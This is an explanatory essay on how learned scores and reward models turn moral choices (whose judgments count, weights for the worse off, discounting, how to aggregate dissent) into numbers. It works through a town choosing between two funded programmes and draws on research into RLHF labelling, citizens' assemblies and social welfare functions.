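Defenders of learned scores reply that every institution already optimises a proxy, and often a worse one. Social media companies maximise clicks, schools maximise exam results, and governments watch national income. A score that even roughly tracks people's wellbeing could be an improvement.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and users did not prefer the algorithm's political choices. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger but may also have shown them fewer opposing views. A target can do good even when people game it. England required its emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours, and hospitals responded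 partly by admitting people they would otherwise have sent home. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimate that the rule still cut deaths among the affected patients by about 14%.

The council can make the same comparison with its 1,000 plans. If scores and true values follow bell curves, the winner's expected true value is 3.24 times the correlation between the two. An old measure with a correlation of 0.3 gives 1.0, and a learned one with a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6. The council should switch, even though the winning plan will still, on average, fall short of its new score.

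The reply is weaker if the new score comes with a much more powerful search. Officials who compare ten plans with the old measure can expect a true value of about 0.5. If a program searches 1,000 plans with a heavy-tailed score, like the one in the Cauchy example, the expected true value is close to zero, even if that score is more accurate on most plans. Whether the council should switch depends on how the new score performs on the plans the program finds. To check this, the council needs a measure that the program isn't optimising, such as a yearly survey of randomly chosen residents. It also needs the power to go back to the old plan if the survey results get worse while the score improves.

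## Which moral choices remain, and where are they made?

A council that wants to check its scores against a yearly survey has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and how to turn the answers into one number. Bentham's legislator faced the same decisions. According to the relocation thesis, these decisions remain under machine learning but are made somewhere harder to see. One way to test this thesis is to follow a single calculation from start to finish.

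### Two programmes and one budget

Suppose a town can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A would give debt advice to 1,000 people, raising their ratings of their own lives from 3 to 3.4 out of 10 for a year. Programme B would keep the parks open later, raising the ratings of 5,000 people from 7 to 7.1 for a year. Multiplying the number of people by the gain in points and by the years it lasts gives 400 point-years for A and 500 for B.

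British officials already do sums like this. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a point-year at £13,000, which would make A worth £5.2 million and B £6.5 million. What Works Wellbeing (2020), a British research centre, states what the plain sum assumes: every person counts equally, and so does every point on the scale. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the town's result:

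| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 400 | 500 |
| Gains to the badly off count double | 800 | 500 |
| A's effect lasts two years | 800 | 500 |
| A step low on the scale counts 1.5 times a step high on it | 600 | 500 |

Much smaller changes would also be enough, because A needs only a 25% increase to tie. It wins if gains to people at 3 count 1.3 times as much, if its effect lasts 16 months, or if each step on the scale is worth 6% more than the step above it.

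Researchers could settle how long the effects last by collecting more data, since they can survey the participants again. In one of the Treasury's illustrations, a programme costs £550 per person and raises life satisfaction by 0.7 points during 12 weeks of group support and by 0.5 afterwards. That averages 0.55 over the year, so a point-year costs £1,000, far less than the £3,158 in a rival £2,000 programme. But if the gain vanished when the group stopped meeting, the average would be only 0.16, and a point-year would cost about £3,400, more than in the rival programme.

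The dispute about the scale is only partly a question of fact. Response times and people's later behaviour give some evidence about the size of the steps, but researchers need assumptions to interpret it. Officials can't wait for the dispute to end. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a linear conversion, in which every step is worth the same amount of money. Ease of use was one of the criteria for choosing it.

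No amount of data could settle whether gains to the badly off should count double.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it. It is easy to confuse with a claim about the scale. Suppose the town adds up the square roots of people's ratings instead of the ratings themselves. A then raises the total by 112 and B by 94, so A wins. A designer might take square roots because they believe a step near the bottom of the scale improves a life more than a step near the top. A prioritarian might take them because they believe the steps are equal but improving a bad life is more important. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the formula doesn't show which reason the designer had.

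The Treasury multiplies income gains in the poorest fifth of the population by 2.4, because an extra pound is worth more to someone with little money. A utilitarian with no special concern for the poor could accept this weight, since it reflects how much good a pound does, but it is easily confused with giving the poor priority. In the guidance's example of a youth programme, the weight raises the yearly benefit of getting 200 people into work from £4.6 million to £7.5 million. But the officials don't apply it to the extra life satisfaction those people get from having a job.

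Leaving out weights is also a choice, because it gives everyone a weight of 1 even if the developer never thinks about priority. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that optimising any unweighted average, even an ordinary accuracy score, amounts to a statement about how to distribute value.

### Who answers and who counts

The town chose life satisfaction as its measure before doing any of these calculations. People who escape debt may rate their lives higher without enjoying their days much more, so a measure of daily pleasure might favour the parks. Developers of a reward model make this choice when they write the question for the labellers.

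Developers also decide, often without saying so, what job the labellers are doing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf.

If the town's labellers are standing in for the council, the town should hire people who think as the council does and treat disagreement as error. If they are estimating how much debt advice helps, it should hire people who know about debt. If they have authority of their own, it needs a representative sample of residents and a good reason before it overrules them. Labellers in any of these roles could be asked "Which programme is better?", so someone who later reads the labels can't tell which role the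 town had in mind.

The choice of labellers affects who benefits. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a simulation in which 100 people from one group, such as men, white people or people aged 45 and over, chose a language model for everyone. This tended to lower the welfare of people outside the group. No model won majority support even when the choice was open to everyone.

Some of those affected can't answer a survey. The Treasury notes that some wellbeing measures suit only people over 15. If each of A's participants has a child who gains 0.15 points because there is less worry at home, A's total rises to 550 and exceeds B's, but a survey of adults would not measure the children's gains.

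The calculation usually accounts for future people through a discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* sets the standard rate at 3.5% a year. At that rate, a benefit 20 years away counts about half as much as one today. At the 1.5% rate that appraisers use for health, it counts about three-quarters as much. Discounting rests partly on a forecast that people will be richer in 20 years, so an extra pound will do them less good. Data can improve that forecast, but they can't show whether a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

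The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, adds that the theory has no agreed value for death. It might be zero, because nothing matters to the dead, or enormously negative, because the living will do almost anything to avoid it. The town's scale doesn't assign death a value either. An extra year of life for someone at 3 produces 3 point-years if death counts as 0, but only 1 if death counts as 2.

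Smith also thinks that recent arguments about insects expose a flaw in utilitarianism. A rough, widely quoted estimate puts the number of living insects at 10 quintillion, or more than a billion for each person. If each counted for a billionth as much as a person, insects would outweigh humanity. No labeller can report what a beetle's life is like, so an insect's weight has to come from a theory about which creatures feel anything. Language models readily generate answers to questions about their preferences, but those answers don't show whether the models have any experiences to count.

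### What to do with dissent

Disagreement is easier to handle when people differ only in degree. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several datasets of moral choices. In the datasets on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, most people favored the same side of each consideration, but to different degrees. In the data from Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare, many people favored opposite sides.

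Suppose half of the town's labellers think that gains to people in debt should count double, while the other half blame those people for their debts and think their gains should count half as much as anyone else's. The average weight is 1.25, at which the two programmes tie, even though every labeller thinks one of them is clearly better.

A reward model constantly makes compromises like this and, as Halpern and colleagues point out, obscures how it reached them. The town could instead vote, follow whichever group has more at stake, or give some people a veto, but it would need a moral reason for any of these.

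### The case against preferences as a foundation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better ways of combining preferences won't solve the problem, because preferences are the wrong foundation. People form their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes in response to bad circumstances. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have long argued that people learn to want what is available to them. A girl who has never seen a woman go to university may not want to go, and a system that satisfies her preferences will not encourage her to.

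Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers mix up different kinds of preference. Suppose a company asks people whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy but poor evidence of whether the company should build the model, because the writers have a claim too. They suggest that writers might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most labellers don't notice some kind of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments of harm will probably repeat it.

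Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, helps its user through a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better, and refuses to harm other people. They expect people to agree on such standards much more easily than on a scale that ranks every outcome. Where people can't agree, they can often run separate systems without hurting each other.

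*Position* (2026), subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", is more pessimistic about preferences, arguing that even coherent and legitimate ones frequently push societies towards dysfunction. That may be true, but someone then has to decide which preferences are aspirations and which are flaws, and people will disagree about that too.

These arguments are strong against treating preferences as the final standard of what is good, but much weaker against using them as evidence, a use that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. Switching to life satisfaction doesn't avoid the problem of adaptation either, since someone who expects little from life may still rate it highly.

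Even with negotiated standards, the town still has to decide, because it has one budget and residents can't each run their own programme. One approach, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is to compare individual complaints instead of totals. Someone at 3 who misses out on 0.4 points has a stronger complaint than anyone who misses out on 0.1, so the town should choose A. But on this approach it should choose A even if B would help 5 million people, which many would find hard to accept.

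### Running the calculation again

The best reply to the relocation thesis is that anyone with the data and the program can rerun a learned calculation with other labellers, weights or time horizons. A council can ask an experienced official to explain a recommendation, but it can't rerun the official's judgment with a different view of the poor to see what changes. Some researchers already build the moral choices in as settings. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies whose preferences developers should spend their labelling budget on, has one setting for the priority of a chosen group and another for aversion to inequality.

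In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested the effect of swapping labellers. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The figure would probably be higher for pairs that divided either group. Yet both sets of labels ranked six language models in the same order, partly by luck. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking.

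Jha could do this only because MultiPref includes each person's labels. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, contains only combined scores, so nobody can use it to find out what a different group would have said. Companies generally don't publish the labels behind their leading models. If outsiders never get the data, they can't rerun the calculation, and it is no easier to inspect than an official's judgment.

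With good records, researchers can even recover the values implied by decisions that officials made without a learned model. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997 and ranked households by a poverty score. The researchers estimated how much different households gained, then calculated which weights on households and outcomes would justify the ranking.

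VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that indigenous households ranked about 60% higher on the poverty score, but also gained much more from the money. After allowing for that larger gain, the researchers found that the ranking implied no extra weight for indigenous households, and perhaps slightly less than for other households. Mexican residents surveyed in 2023 wanted indigenous households to have more weight.

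Björkegren and colleagues also worked out which households other values would favour. A government that cared only about school attendance should have put richer households first, while one that cared only about consumption should have put indigenous households first. People debating the scoring formula could easily miss these moral disagreements.

The researchers used ordinary regression for their main estimates and machine learning as an alternative, so the case depends more on good trial data than on new algorithms. Someone also has to decide which characteristics may affect a household's weight. The weights are those that would justify the ranking, not necessarily those its designers had in mind. Despite these limits, PROGRESA is good evidence that calculation can reveal moral choices as well as hide them.

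### Attempts to choose values openly

Once a choice is visible, someone still has to make it. One proposal is a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people study and discuss an issue before deciding. Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a language model the values of such an assembly, partly because they had found that existing models valued some people's lives more than others'.

The researchers simulated voters instead of polling real citizens. For each question, they wrote six profiles from US census records, including age, occupation and income, and had Llama 3.3 70B vote as each person. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to divide its answers in the same proportions. On questions that weren't in the training data, the smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell.

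This is good evidence that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, and that the change carries over to new questions about similar outcomes. It is weak evidence of what an assembly would want. The simulated citizens voted without discussing anything, and six is too few to reflect majority opinion reliably. If 60% of the population prefers an outcome, six randomly chosen people will produce a majority against it 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time.

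The researchers also made every citizen either a Democrat or a Republican, with equal probability, which left out independents. They instructed the model not to give Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones. These details appear only in the appendix, although they could easily affect which values the assembly endorses.

Other projects have asked real people which values AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In 2024 Saffron Huang and colleagues reported that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was about as capable. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about the values that should guide ChatGPT's answers to three divisive questions, including one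 about abortion. The participants then judged which values were wiser. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't rated the wisest.

Both projects found a good deal of agreement, but on general principles, and the town needs a specific weight. A principle such as "pay special attention to people who are struggling" fits a weight of 1.1, which favours B, just as well as a weight of 3, which favours A.

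### Could a model learn the moral weights?

A model might be able to supply the number. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to learn a policymaker's rule for combining people's utilities from past decisions. They study rules of this form, where u is each person's utility:

Social welfare = (average of uᵖ)^(1/p)

If p is 1, the rule is the ordinary average. As p falls, the worse off count for more, and as it approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. Of the town's two programmes, B ranks higher if p is 1 and A ranks higher if p is below about 0.7. A program could estimate an official's p from many such choices. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples it needs stays manageable even if the official is somewhat inconsistent.

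The town would then have to decide whose p to learn. Suppose it trains separate models on the decisions of council officers, taxpayers and people in debt. The models' weights for gains to the badly off are 1, 1.2 and 3, respectively. The mean is 1.73, which favours A, but the median is 1.2, which favours B. The town could train a fourth model on people's opinions about means and medians. But it would have to choose whose opinions to collect and how to combine them, and the same question would recur at every later stage.

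For AI in general, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) concludes, citing the researcher Seth Baum, that social choice methods such as voting seem unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to combine them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Baum's view that a system's designer necessarily makes a moral choice in picking the rule for combining views. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't remove that choice, because it doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets.

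A common reply is that all moral inquiry has to start from some judgments and correct them along the way. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the process as revising principles and judgments about particular cases until the two no longer conflict. The town might begin with the rule that gains count double for anyone below 3.5. Under that rule, a gain of 0.3 for someone at 3.4 counts for more than a gain of 0.5 for someone at 3.6. If that seems absurd, the town can replace the cutoff with a weight that falls gradually.

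*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Developers would filter people's moral judgments for quality, consistency and bias, then adjust the judgments and written principles to fit each other. This could correct some errors in a set of labels, but developers would first have to decide what counts as bias.

The reply shows that learned weights aren't uniquely arbitrary, because officials and philosophers also start from judgments they can't prove. But consistency is a weak test, because the man in Robbins's caste example could adjust his other opinions until they fit his prejudice, and no measurement would show that he was wrong.

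A model could still help by searching thousands of cases for conflicting judgments, which no council has time to do. It might find that residents want gains to the badly off to count double when the programme is debt advice but not when it is drug treatment. The residents would then have to decide whether to keep that distinction or drop it as a prejudice.
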